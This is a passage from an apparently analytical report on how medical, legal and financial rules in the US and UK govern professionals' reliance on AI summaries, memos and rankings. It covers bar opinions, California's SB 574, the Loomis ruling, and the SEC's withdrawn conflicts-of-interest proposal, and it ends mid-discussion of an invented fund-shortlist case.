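The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, adopted guidance on AI in 2024. The guidance holds doctors responsible for their decisions whether or not they follow an AI recommendation. A doctor who follows one should be ready to give a rationale, and following it without one may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from a recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly.

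The guidance treats exercising judgment as a duty in its own right, so a good outcome does not excuse the lack of a rationale. But a doctor who departs from the AI's advice is expected to record a reason, while one who follows it need only be ready to give one, which gives a tired doctor a small incentive to agree. Some clinicians in the trauma-care experiment already worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI. The Federation cannot discipline anyone itself, so its guidance matters only as far as state boards apply it.

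The AMA's Code of Medical Ethics requires physicians to use sound medical judgment on their patients' behalf. The AMA's 2023 principles on AI call for set points at which a human intervenes in any clinical decision that AI influences. They also call for doctors to apply clinical judgment earlier in the care plan when the potential harm is greater. Of the medical texts, this comes closest to addressing earlier influence, because it covers when the doctor starts thinking as well as who decides. But the AMA had in mind a doctor interpreting or acting on a recommendation, and its principles are a membership body's policy, not a licensing rule.

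The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors in the UK and can begin proceedings that end their careers. Its advice on new technology is that doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take with AI and should work within their competence. A more useful duty is in the January 2024 version of its general standards, *Good medical practice*, which require doctors to assess the patient's condition adequately, taking account of the history, and to propose treatment only when they have adequate knowledge of the patient's health.

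In the hypothetical emergency case, the Federation's guidance barely applies because the AI summary gave the doctor no recommendation to follow or reject. The GMC's duty fits better, because the knee operation was part of the patient's history and the summary mentioned it. If the summary had omitted the operation, the question would be whether an adequate assessment required opening the full chart while six other patients waited. None of these standards specifies when a doctor may rely on a summary alone, and whether the doctor would also be liable for malpractice is a separate question.

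### The American Bar Association's rules

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary body, but most US states have adopted its Model Rules of Professional Conduct as binding rules, with local changes. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, advisory guidance on how the rules apply to generative AI.

Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes thoroughness and preparation. Under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand a tool's abilities and limits and independently verify or review its output as much as the tool and the task require. A lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts, for example, need not read every contract if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found those summaries accurate. This is sensible advice on accuracy, but the test would reveal a slant only if the lawyer also checked whether each summary put the important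 terms where a reader would notice them.

Model Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgment and give candid advice. The committee concluded that lawyers may not rely solely on generative AI for tasks that call for such judgment. The word "solely" makes this restriction easy to satisfy, since a lawyer who reads an AI memo, changes two sentences and sends it on has arguably not relied solely on the tool.

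Model Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, partly to make clear that the rule covers outside services. A supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the help is compatible with the lawyer's duties. For AI vendors, the committee's suggested checks mostly concern confidentiality, security and conflicts of interest, but a firm could also ask a vendor how its product orders search results.

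The opinion addresses influence most directly under Model Rule 1.4, on communication. A lawyer must consult the client if an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as when the lawyer relies on it to evaluate the likely outcome of litigation. The client then knows to ask about the tool, but the consultation doesn't show either of them the direction of any bias in its output.

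### Colorado's reminder

On 8 January 2026 Colorado became the first US jurisdiction to adopt AI-specific amendments to its ethics rules for lawyers, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) left the rules themselves unchanged but added a paragraph to the introductory section on scope, under which a lawyer who uses technology "directly or indirectly" may face discipline for a resulting violation. It also revised one comment on competence and added another. The new comment lists ten other rules that AI can implicate and ends with a reminder that relying on technology does not diminish the duty to exercise independent judgment.

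Rule 2.1, on independent judgment, is not among the ten rules listed, although the list is open-ended and the closing sentence addresses the same subject. Colorado Lawyer accurately calls the amendments "modest and neutral". The drafters started from the principle that the rules already apply whatever technology a lawyer uses, and they wanted to avoid amending them each time the technology changed. They did not try to explain how a lawyer exercises independent judgment after reading a machine's summary.

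### California's two drafts

California's Supreme Court asked the state bar in August 2025 to consider adding its AI guidance to the comments on its rules. The bar's ethics committee produced a first draft in March 2026. The draft comment on competence, as quoted by LawNext (2026), states that a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. According to LawNext, the comment had no exception for routine or low-stakes tasks.

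In the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), the comment on competence requires lawyers who use AI to exercise professional judgment "over all aspects of that use", including inputs and outputs. The committee rewrote the comment in June after public feedback. The new version no longer requires lawyers to verify every output, but they must verify that any authority they cite to a client or another party exists and is accurate. A separate comment, which the committee left unchanged, requires lawyers to make sure that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

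Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the revision as broadening the competence requirement. The revision does cover more of the process, including how a lawyer words a prompt. A lawyer who asks "what are the risks in this claim?" will probably get a more pessimistic memo than one who asks for the best arguments on each side, and the first draft would have covered only the memo. The revision's phrase "all aspects" could also include the choice of tool and its settings. But the revision requires lawyers to use judgment without specifying what that involves, whereas the first draft specified what they should do with an output.

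The comment on communicating with clients became weaker. The March draft would have required lawyers to inform clients if technology materially affected the "decision-making process" of the representation, among other triggers. The June version dropped that trigger. Under it, lawyers are to evaluate what they need to communicate based on the facts, including how new the technology is and how sophisticated the client is.

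Comments on the June draft closed on 6 August, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer, submitted a comment on proportionate review and verification, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *GRSM Partner Jonathan Morris Submits Supplemental Comments to California State Bar*. The amendments must still go to the bar's trustees and then the state Supreme Court, and neither appears to have acted on them since the comments closed.

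The trustees did approve new practical guidance in May, and it describes the problem better than either draft. Under the text presented in Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, competence requires the attorney to keep control of strategy and to check output for material that is misleading, incomplete or biased, as well as false. The guidance covers tools that "generate, select, summarize, or act upon legal information". It warns that AI agents may prioritise issues and so shape strategic decisions that belong to the attorney. A research memo from an ordinary chatbot can do the same, though the guidance raises this risk mainly for agents.

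### The California statute

The state legislature also passed Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an attorney may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Attorneys must take reasonable steps to verify AI outputs and correct errors, and must tell the court if they used generative AI for a document they submit. A responsible attorney must personally verify every citation in a court filing.

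The statute does not define "delegate", and in August Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) raised the question of what the word means. The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026), reads the statute as allowing AI to help with research, drafting and document review while the attorney remains responsible for the legal judgment. On that reading, a lawyer could let a tool select and order the cases and still comply, as long as the lawyer then made the judgment.

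Lawmakers were mainly worried about errors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) refers to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on "errant outputs". CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill required an attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The final version requires only that the attorney "personally verified" it. The change may mean little if verifying a case involves reading it. But a lawyer who only confirms that a case exists, which takes a few seconds, may not notice that a memo has given it too little weight.

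Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* quotes Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, who considers the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. The firm replies that court rules and ethics opinions are not as uniform or enforceable as a statute. Both points seem fair, but neither concerns selection or ordering.

Other bars are still writing their own rules. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on verification, on bias and "consequential uses", and on AI summaries of conversations. A New York City Bar committee wants a national AI framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

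### Solicitors and barristers in England and Wales

Regulators in England and Wales govern lawyers' use of AI mainly through general conduct rules. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires solicitors to act with independence, provide a competent service, remain accountable for work they supervise and put clients in a position to make informed decisions about their options. The Bar Standards Board's rules distinguish exercising judgment from being accountable for it more clearly than most AI guidance does. Barristers must use their own professional judgment, and they are personally responsible for their work and must be able to justify their decisions.

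The leading judgment on AI, given by the High Court in June 2025, dealt with two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, in which lawyers had put false authorities before judges. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and warned that serious breaches could amount to contempt of court.

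English duties to the court also cover some omissions. A barrister must take reasonable steps to ensure that the court has all relevant decisions and legislation, whichever side they favour. The ABA's equivalent is narrower, as a lawyer must disclose authority only if it is directly adverse, comes from the controlling jurisdiction and is known to the lawyer. A barrister who filed an argument based on an incomplete AI search could therefore breach the English duty without knowing about the missing case. Neither duty applies to private advice on whether to settle.

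The SRA has also influenced what a tool does. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts, and announced that, because of the risk of invented cases, the system would not be able to propose case law. The SRA could address the tool's design because the tool was part of the law firm it was authorising. A solicitor who buys a research product from an outside vendor does not need the SRA to approve it.

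### Loomis and the five cautions

Judges, too, must reach their own view. The best-known US ruling on whether software can interfere with their independence is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the assessment when sentencing him to six years in prison.

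Loomis argued that this violated due process because the company kept its method secret, the score described groups instead of him, and the tool took account of his sex. The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a score but may not let it determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry five written cautions:

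- the company's trade secrets prevent disclosure of how the tool weighs factors
- the scores identify groups at high risk, not particular people
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
- its makers designed it for decisions by the prison authorities, not for sentencing

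The requirement to give independent reasons concerns how the judge decides, but it applies only after the judge has seen the score. In a serious case, a judge anchored by the score can usually find other reasons for a severe sentence. The trial judge later stated that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but no one can test it, and people are poor at knowing what has influenced them.

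The cautions are more unusual because the court was regulating how a tool's output is presented, by deciding what a judge must read alongside it. Their weakness is that a judge who learns that the score may overstate the risk for minority offenders still has to guess by how much, and could either ignore the warning or overcorrect. Writing a caution also requires knowing a tool's general faults, so it would be much harder to write one for an AI summary whose omissions differ from case to case.

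### Core judicial functions

The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 advises judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to verify all AI-generated content independently. The judiciary described the unpublished guidance in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley after two judges acknowledged that AI had contributed to court documents containing errors. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026) relays these details from a Reuters report. A 24-member task force has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and its chair, Judge Sidney Thomas, expects further proposals within the next year.

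Formal rulemaking looks less certain. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving a prominent project amid disputes over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI.

California leaves much about AI use in the courts to individual courts. Its Rule of Court 10.430 requires them to set AI policies for judges and staff, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*. Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025) explains that the rule applies broad legal and ethical principles to AI instead of prescribing how courts may use it. Amendments to Senate Bill 574 would have required judges to disclose whether they or anyone researching or drafting a ruling had relied on generative AI, as the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly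 committee* reported. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed.

In England and Wales, the AI guidance for judges, last updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that turns up new information the judge cannot verify. But it lists summarising large bodies of text as potentially useful, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate.

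### Is summarising a record a core function?

Some uses of AI in the courts are plainly not core functions. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court where people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals last year, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits use it to check whether filings meet technical requirements. According to InternetUA, Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit stresses that the AI only flags a filing for correction and does not reject the appeal.

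Summarising is harder to classify. One argument for treating it as routine help is that judges have long relied on law clerks to condense the record. Another is that the parties file their own accounts, so a judge who reads both briefs may learn what the summary missed. In a long case, a judge working from a good summary may also understand the evidence better than one who skims 3,000 pages.

On the other side, deciding which facts matter is part of deciding the case. If a summary omits a witness who contradicted the police, the judge cannot weigh that evidence. A clerk can be just as selective, but the judge can ask the clerk about an omission, and different clerks omit different things. A single product used in hundreds of chambers could repeat the same omission in all of them. The briefs are also a weaker safeguard when one party has no lawyer, as in nearly half of the Ninth Circuit's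 appeals.

How much a judge delegates to an AI summary probably depends on how the judge uses it. Using one to find a passage, or to refresh the memory after reading the evidence, delegates little. If the judge relies on the summary instead of reviewing disputed evidence that could change the result, the judge has delegated part of the adjudication to it, even if the judge writes every word of the ruling. Judges may not see it that way. In the federal survey, far more of them used AI for legal research than thought it informed their decisions.

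California's Senate Bill 574 has stricter wording for arbitrators, whom parties appoint to settle disputes privately, out of court. They may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. A rule like this could cover summaries if selecting the relevant facts is part of that process. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information "outside the record" without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, letting them comment. That duty would not seem to apply to a summary of the record itself, although the parties' comments would be a good way to find out what the summary had left out.

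### The research memo under these rules

In the invented contract dispute, a manufacturer claimed $400,000 and its lawyer advised accepting $150,000. If legal costs and partial awards are ignored, that is good advice only if the chance of winning is below 37.5%. The AI memo cited ten real cases, six of them losses, so a lawyer who only counted them would put the chance at 40%. But one of the four wins, cited at the end of the memo, came from the court that would hear any appeal. A ruling from that court should usually count for more than several from courts that could not bind the trial judge. The order of the cases therefore mattered if it led the lawyer to estimate, say, a 30% chance when a fair reading would have suggested 50%.

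| Duty | Would it catch an invented case? | Would it catch the slanted memo? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that cited cases exist | Yes | No |
| Verify that they are still good law and support the point | Yes | Only if the appeal court's ruling undermines one of the losses |
| Exercise judgment over all aspects of AI use | Yes | In principle, but a breach is hard to prove |
| Research and analyse the law competently | Yes | Yes, if the lawyer gave the appeal court's ruling too little weight |
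| Explain the matter so that the client can decide | Not reliably | Yes, if the client never heard about that ruling |
| Supervise outside assistance | Sometimes | Perhaps, if the firm asked how the product orders cases |

The lawyer confirmed that all ten cases existed, which is the requirement that courts and bars most often enforce. California's bar publicised three disciplinary matters in April 2026, all involving fabricated authorities in court filings. In another case, a bar judge refused entry to an alternative discipline programme for an attorney accused of using nonexistent citations, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*. A Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for State Farm, an insurer, $999.99 over invented cases and quotations. A fine of $1,000 would have triggered a mandatory report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm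 Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

Rules against citing cases out of context would not help the client either, because they apply to what a lawyer tells a court, and this memo was internal. Each quotation also represented its case fairly, and the distortion came from the order of the quotations and the heading.

The duty of competence is the most promising basis for a case against the lawyer, because a thorough lawyer would ask which of the ten rulings binds the trial judge. The memo contained the answer, so the lawyer cannot blame the tool for omitting it. But a disciplinary case would be hard to bring, because California's competence rule covers only failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated, and one poorly weighed settlement is probably none of these. If the tool had left out the appeal court's ruling, a disciplinary body would have to decide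 whether a competent lawyer would have run a second search.

The duty to explain addresses the harm more directly, since the decision to settle belongs to the client. Under Model Rule 1.4, a lawyer must explain a matter well enough for the client to make an informed decision. A client who hears that "most of these cases lost" but does not hear about the favourable ruling cannot make one. Under Formal Opinion 512, the lawyer should also consult the client about the tool, because its output influenced the assessment of the claim's prospects. Neither duty helps if the lawyer sincerely believes the memo was balanced, and a client who does not know about the ruling has no reason to complain.

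Even if the lawyer later noticed the mistake, the client might not find out. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a meeting of its ethics-rules committee reproduces a comment that ABA committees have proposed adding to Model Rule 1.4. Under the proposed comment, a lawyer should promptly tell a current client about a material error, such as one that a disinterested lawyer would expect to cause financial loss. The duty would not cover an error the lawyer discovers only after the relationship has ended, as it often does when a case settles.

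Of the duties in the table, only supervision under Model Rule 5.3 could reach the vendor's design choice, and only through the firm. The vendor put adverse cases first because customers had complained of surprises. That is a reasonable motive, and some lawyers do need protection from their own optimism. No bar rule clearly requires a firm to ask about the ordering, but a firm that did ask could keep it and tell its lawyers to read the last case as carefully as the first, or ask the vendor to put binding rulings at the top, whichever side they favour.

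## Recommendations, conflicts of interest and clients' interests in finance

Financial firms often earn more from some of their clients' choices than from others, unlike the vendor of the research tool in the invented contract dispute, which earned nothing extra if the client settled. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) gives several examples from finance. A firm that charges a percentage of the money it manages earns more when a client moves retirement savings into its accounts, and a firm that charges commission earns more when a client trades more often. Some fund companies also share revenue with the firms that sell their funds.

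Financial regulators have long dealt with conflicts of interest, so their rules address the interests behind a piece of advice more directly than most medical or legal codes do. But many of these rules apply only once someone has made a recommendation or given what the law regards as advice.

### What counts as a recommendation

In the US, the SEC decides from the circumstances whether a broker has made a recommendation. It considers whether an investor could reasonably see the broker's message as a call to action, and whether it would reasonably influence the investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely the broker tailors the message to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. Telling a customer that a certain fund suits their retirement plans is a recommendation, but a page where anyone can look up funds by name usually is not.

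A broker that makes a recommendation to a retail customer (someone investing for personal or household purposes) must act in that customer's best interest. A broker that only carries out customers' own orders must still seek good terms for each trade, but the best-interest rule does not require it to consider whether the trade is wise. The trading app Robinhood told the SEC in a 2021 letter that the rule does not apply to its self-directed model.

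Customers who choose their own investments can still be influenced. The SEC had asked for comments that year on behavioural prompts, game-like features and targeted marketing in investing apps, and received more than 2,300 responses. A submission from Pace University described a survey in which many participants believed that lists of top movers, analysts' ratings and push notifications had influenced their decisions. The survey shows that investors can feel steered by messages that may not legally count as recommendations, though it cannot show how large the effect was.

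### Brokers and investment advisers in the United States

Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, sets the standard for brokers' recommendations to retail customers. A broker must disclose the important facts about fees and conflicts. The broker must also understand the product and have a reasonable basis for believing it is in the customer's best interest, given its cost and the reasonably available alternatives. The firm must have written policies to identify its conflicts and, at a minimum, disclose or eliminate them.

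The regulation is stricter about incentives that affect individual brokers. Firms must mitigate incentives that could lead brokers to put their own or the firm's interests first, and must eliminate time-limited contests that reward staff for selling particular securities. If only the firm stands to gain, disclosure is often enough. This distinction made sense when firms influenced recommendations mainly through brokers' pay, but software can favour the firm's most profitable fund without giving the broker any incentive.

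Investment advisers, who typically charge for continuing advice, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The duty covers the whole relationship, including each recommendation. It consists of a duty of care, which requires advice in the client's best interest, and a duty of loyalty, which requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly. The disclosure must be specific enough for the client to give informed consent, so an adviser who has a conflict cannot say only that one "may" exist.

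A 2022 case against Charles Schwab shows that disclosure duties can cover how a firm sets up its software. Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, a service in which software builds and manages the client's portfolio, as having no advisory fee. According to the SEC, Schwab also advertised a disciplined method for building portfolios but had set their cash levels in advance to secure a certain amount of revenue for an affiliate. Clients with more cash could miss out on gains when markets rose. Schwab paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The case was about what Schwab had told its clients, so a firm that set the same cash levels and clearly explained why would have had a much better defence.

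### The SEC's 2023 proposal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules that went beyond disclosure. They would have applied whenever a broker or investment adviser used a "covered technology" in an interaction with an investor. The SEC defined this as an analytical, technological or computational method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The definition covered large language models and much simpler tools, whether the firm built or licensed them.

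The SEC chose these verbs to reach more than recommendations, explaining that they covered design features and messages that nudge, prompt, cue or influence an investor. An "investor interaction" likewise included providing information, advertising, or using discretion to trade in a client's account. NYU's *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts* points out that the rule for brokers covered only retail investors, while the one for advisers had no such limit.

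| Covered by the proposal | Not covered | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Software that studies an investor's browsing and spending, then sends research on particular products | A web page showing the investor's balance and past performance | Whether the tool guides or only informs |
| A spreadsheet that uses past market correlations to recommend a mix of assets | A prediction of whether the investor will qualify for an affiliate's credit card | Whether the tool affects an investment |
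| Software that generates a recommendation, which a broker then emails to a customer | A forecast of how much cash the firm itself will need | Whether the results reach an investor |

The proposal also covered tools that only staff see, if staff used the results in dealing with an investor (last row). In one of the SEC's examples, software gives an adviser insights into a client's needs, and the adviser combines them with existing knowledge when making a suggestion in a face-to-face meeting. The firm would still have had to examine the software for conflicts, even though the client never sees it and the adviser is free to ignore its output.

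The SEC asked commenters whether it should exclude from its proposal tools that a firm's staff use when communicating with investors. It also excluded back-office work, giving document review as a possible example. A tool that summarises investment research for advisers is therefore hard to classify. Summarising documents sounds like office work, but if an adviser suggests a fund to a client because of a summary, the tool has probably guided an investment.

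For any tool within scope, the firm would have had to look for conflicts in both its actual use and any reasonably foreseeable use. A conflict would have existed if the technology took into account the interest of the firm or a staff member. The firm would then have had to decide whether the conflict put that interest ahead of the investor's. If it did, disclosure would not have been enough, and the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. For example, it could have removed its own revenue from the factors used in a ranking, or adjusted the ranking so that this revenue could no longer move a worse product above a better one.

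The SEC treated an error that favoured the firm as a conflict of interest even if nobody had planned it. For example, a tool might compare funds using current, lower costs for the firm's own products and outdated, higher costs for identical products from competitors. The SEC also gave a more sinister example of a chatbot set up to solicit only people whose online data suggested that they were heavy gamblers, because they might make riskier investments that were more profitable for the firm.

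Firms would also have had to document how they evaluated each technology, its material features, the conflicts they found and how they dealt with them. They would have had to review all this at least once a year and keep records for SEC examiners. According to the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gary Gensler, then its chair, saw the plan as building on existing legal standards. Its principle did, since brokers and advisers already had to avoid putting their own interests first, but requiring firms to examine and sometimes redesign their software, whatever they had disclosed, was much newer.

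The SEC's proposal is the clearest attempt in medicine, law or finance to regulate influence before a decision. It would have required a firm to check whether a tool steered people in the firm's favour and to correct this before any harm occurred. The duty would have applied even if no one had made a recommendation, and whether or not an adviser noticed the bias. By contrast, the FDA's exemption for decision support depends on whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation, and most bar rules concern what a lawyer does with a memo.

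The proposal still covered only influence that served the firm. If the outdated costs had made competitors' funds look cheaper, there would have been no conflict under it, although the investor might have lost just as much. The SEC left such errors to the ordinary duties of brokers and advisers. A similar rule for hospitals might have covered Practice Fusion's sponsored opioid alert, but not the badly ordered chart summary in the emergency case, because the summary's maker had nothing to gain. The exclusion for tools that only inform was also hard to sustain, because the period chosen for a page of past returns can influence an investor's decision. The SEC asked whether it had drawn this exclusion in the right place.

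### The objections and the withdrawal

The SEC had recorded 53 comments on its proposed data analytics rule when the comment period closed in October 2023, most of them from industry opponents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*. Financial services groups warned that the rule could restrict access to retirement products. Consumer advocates thought it could protect investors from the power of big data.

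The most persuasive objection was that the rule was too broad. The SEC wanted it to remain useful as technology changed, but a definition broad enough to include future tools also covered many ordinary calculations. A firm that had used the same asset-allocation spreadsheet for twenty years would have had to evaluate it for conflicts, document the results and repeat the review every year.

Firms had already argued in 2021 that disclosure was sufficient. In its letter that year, Robinhood wrote that conflicts are not new in finance and that investors can navigate them if firms disclose them adequately. This argument is reasonable for a visible charge, such as a commission on each trade, but weaker for a ranking. A client who knows that the firm earns more from some funds still does not know whether those earnings affected the order of a list, or which fund would otherwise have come first.

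The SEC had considered a narrower version that would have applied only to brokers' interactions that fall short of a recommendation. This would have covered the prompts that Regulation Best Interest misses, at a lower cost. But it would have left out software that helps a broker choose what to recommend, on the assumption that the existing duty already dealt with the problem.

The SEC at one stage planned to gather more feedback on its proposed rule before going further, as The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Appear to Consider Lengthening Timeline for AI Rule* reported. Instead, under a new chair, Paul Atkins, it announced on 12 June 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) gives 17 June as the effective date. The agency does not intend to issue a final rule based on the proposal and would have to issue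 a new one to pursue such a rule later.

Thirteen other proposals were dropped at the same time. One would have barred investment advisers from outsourcing certain functions unless they first met minimum requirements. It could have given firms a specific duty to check some of the AI services they buy. Without it, advisers who buy an AI tool have to work out what their general duties require.

### What US regulators say now

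Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, told advisers in October 2026 not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). In February, he had acknowledged that it was unclear whether AI tools could count as marketing or investment advice, whether they could require registration, and who would be responsible for the information they generate, as Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports. These questions remain open, so an adviser who follows the October advice has to design controls without knowing how the SEC will classify the tool.

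Daly's speeches suggest a return to disclosure and established compliance practices. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports Daly's view that fear of liability is slowing AI adoption but should not be an insurmountable problem. Daly pointed out that the industry had dealt with concerns about earlier algorithmic models through common disclosures and accepted compliance practices. The 2023 proposal, by contrast, was based on the view that disclosure could not adequately deal with conflicts of interest in the newer tools.

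According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), Daly has also said that advisers may use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares at company meetings, but should not replace human judgment with models that can carry out their own recommendations. This keeps a person in charge of the vote but does not address how an AI summary of the proposal might influence that person's decision.

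Some members of Congress are also more worried about software that acts. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked Atkins to explain the SEC's position on brokerage and investment advice delivered through AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. The SEC scheduled a roundtable for 9 November 2026 on how market participants use AI, its risks and costs, and how the agency can support its use (Alois, 2026, *SEC And AI*).

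Examinations may affect firms sooner than any new rule. The SEC included AI in its examination priorities for 2026, and InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners are asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI. Many firms may struggle to answer, since Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, found that few had clear policies on human oversight of AI. In an opinion article, *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, Misra (2026) argued that adding human oversight to AI outputs is often the answer to compliance risks. Oversight works well for errors such as a wrong fee, but not when a ranking takes the firm's revenue into account without the adviser's knowledge.

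In a 2020 report on AI, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, advised firms to supervise how their tools affect the suitability of recommendations, conflicts of interest, customers' risk profiles and the rebalancing of portfolios. In 2024 it reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, including tools from outside suppliers. A broker following the 2020 advice would ask what determines the order of a fund list, although no FINRA rule requires the firm to exclude its own revenue from the ranking.

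### The Consumer Duty and the British advice boundary

The UK's FCA relies less on whether a firm has made a recommendation. Its Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price and value, customers' understanding, and support after a sale.

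These rules can apply directly to how firms present information. The FCA's examples of bad faith include exploiting customers' behavioural biases to create demand for a product. Where appropriate, firms must also test whether customers can understand important communications and use them to make good decisions. A trading app that pushed customers towards risky products with misleading prompts could therefore breach the Duty without recommending anything. But the testing rule applies to communications with customers, and there is no equivalent for the screen an adviser sees.

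A firm's other duties still depend on the type of help it gives. British rules distinguish three levels. With guidance, a firm explains the options without recommending one, for example by describing how bond funds differ from share funds. Since April 2026 an authorised firm can also offer targeted support, by making a suggestion to a group of customers with common characteristics, such as people who hold large sums in cash and will not need the money soon. With a personal recommendation, the firm presents a particular investment as suitable for one customer or bases the suggestion on that customer's circumstances, and it must first gather enough information to judge whether the investment is suitable.

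AI can blur these levels. A chatbot might begin by explaining what a fund is, ask the customer's age and savings, and end by naming a product. Each reply may seem a small step from the last, but the conversation as a whole could amount to personal advice. The firm then needs permission to give that advice and has to meet the suitability rules, even if it meant the chatbot only to give guidance.

The FCA has begun to consider whether these boundaries still work. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, starts from the expectation that firms and consumers will delegate more financial decisions to AI. Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive who led the review, made seven recommendations. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will examine within three to six months which activities need its authorisation.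 The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business, will stay as they are, but the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI.

A&O Shearman also expected examples of good and poor practice later in the year, and the FCA has given such examples in *AI in financial services*. Keeping the Duty unchanged makes sense for firms the FCA already regulates, since a broad duty to deliver good outcomes can apply to rankings as well as brochures. The review of authorisation matters more for companies outside the FCA's reach. A general chatbot may influence a customer's choice of fund before the customer contacts a regulated firm, and a supplier that only sells software to advisers may not need authorisation either.

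### The fund shortlist under both sets of rules

In the invented finance case, the adviser recommended the first of five suitable funds without knowing that the firm had included its own revenue in the tool's ranking. The firm earned 0.40% a year from that fund, which came to $500 more than it would have earned from any of the others.

If the adviser works for a US broker, Regulation Best Interest applies to the final recommendation. The client never saw the tool's list, so the list itself was not a recommendation. The adviser needed a reasonable basis for believing that the fund was in the client's best interest, which required comparing it with available alternatives. Having five suitable funds to compare suggests care, but the comparison was weak if the adviser's only explanation for why the first was better than the second is that the software put it first.

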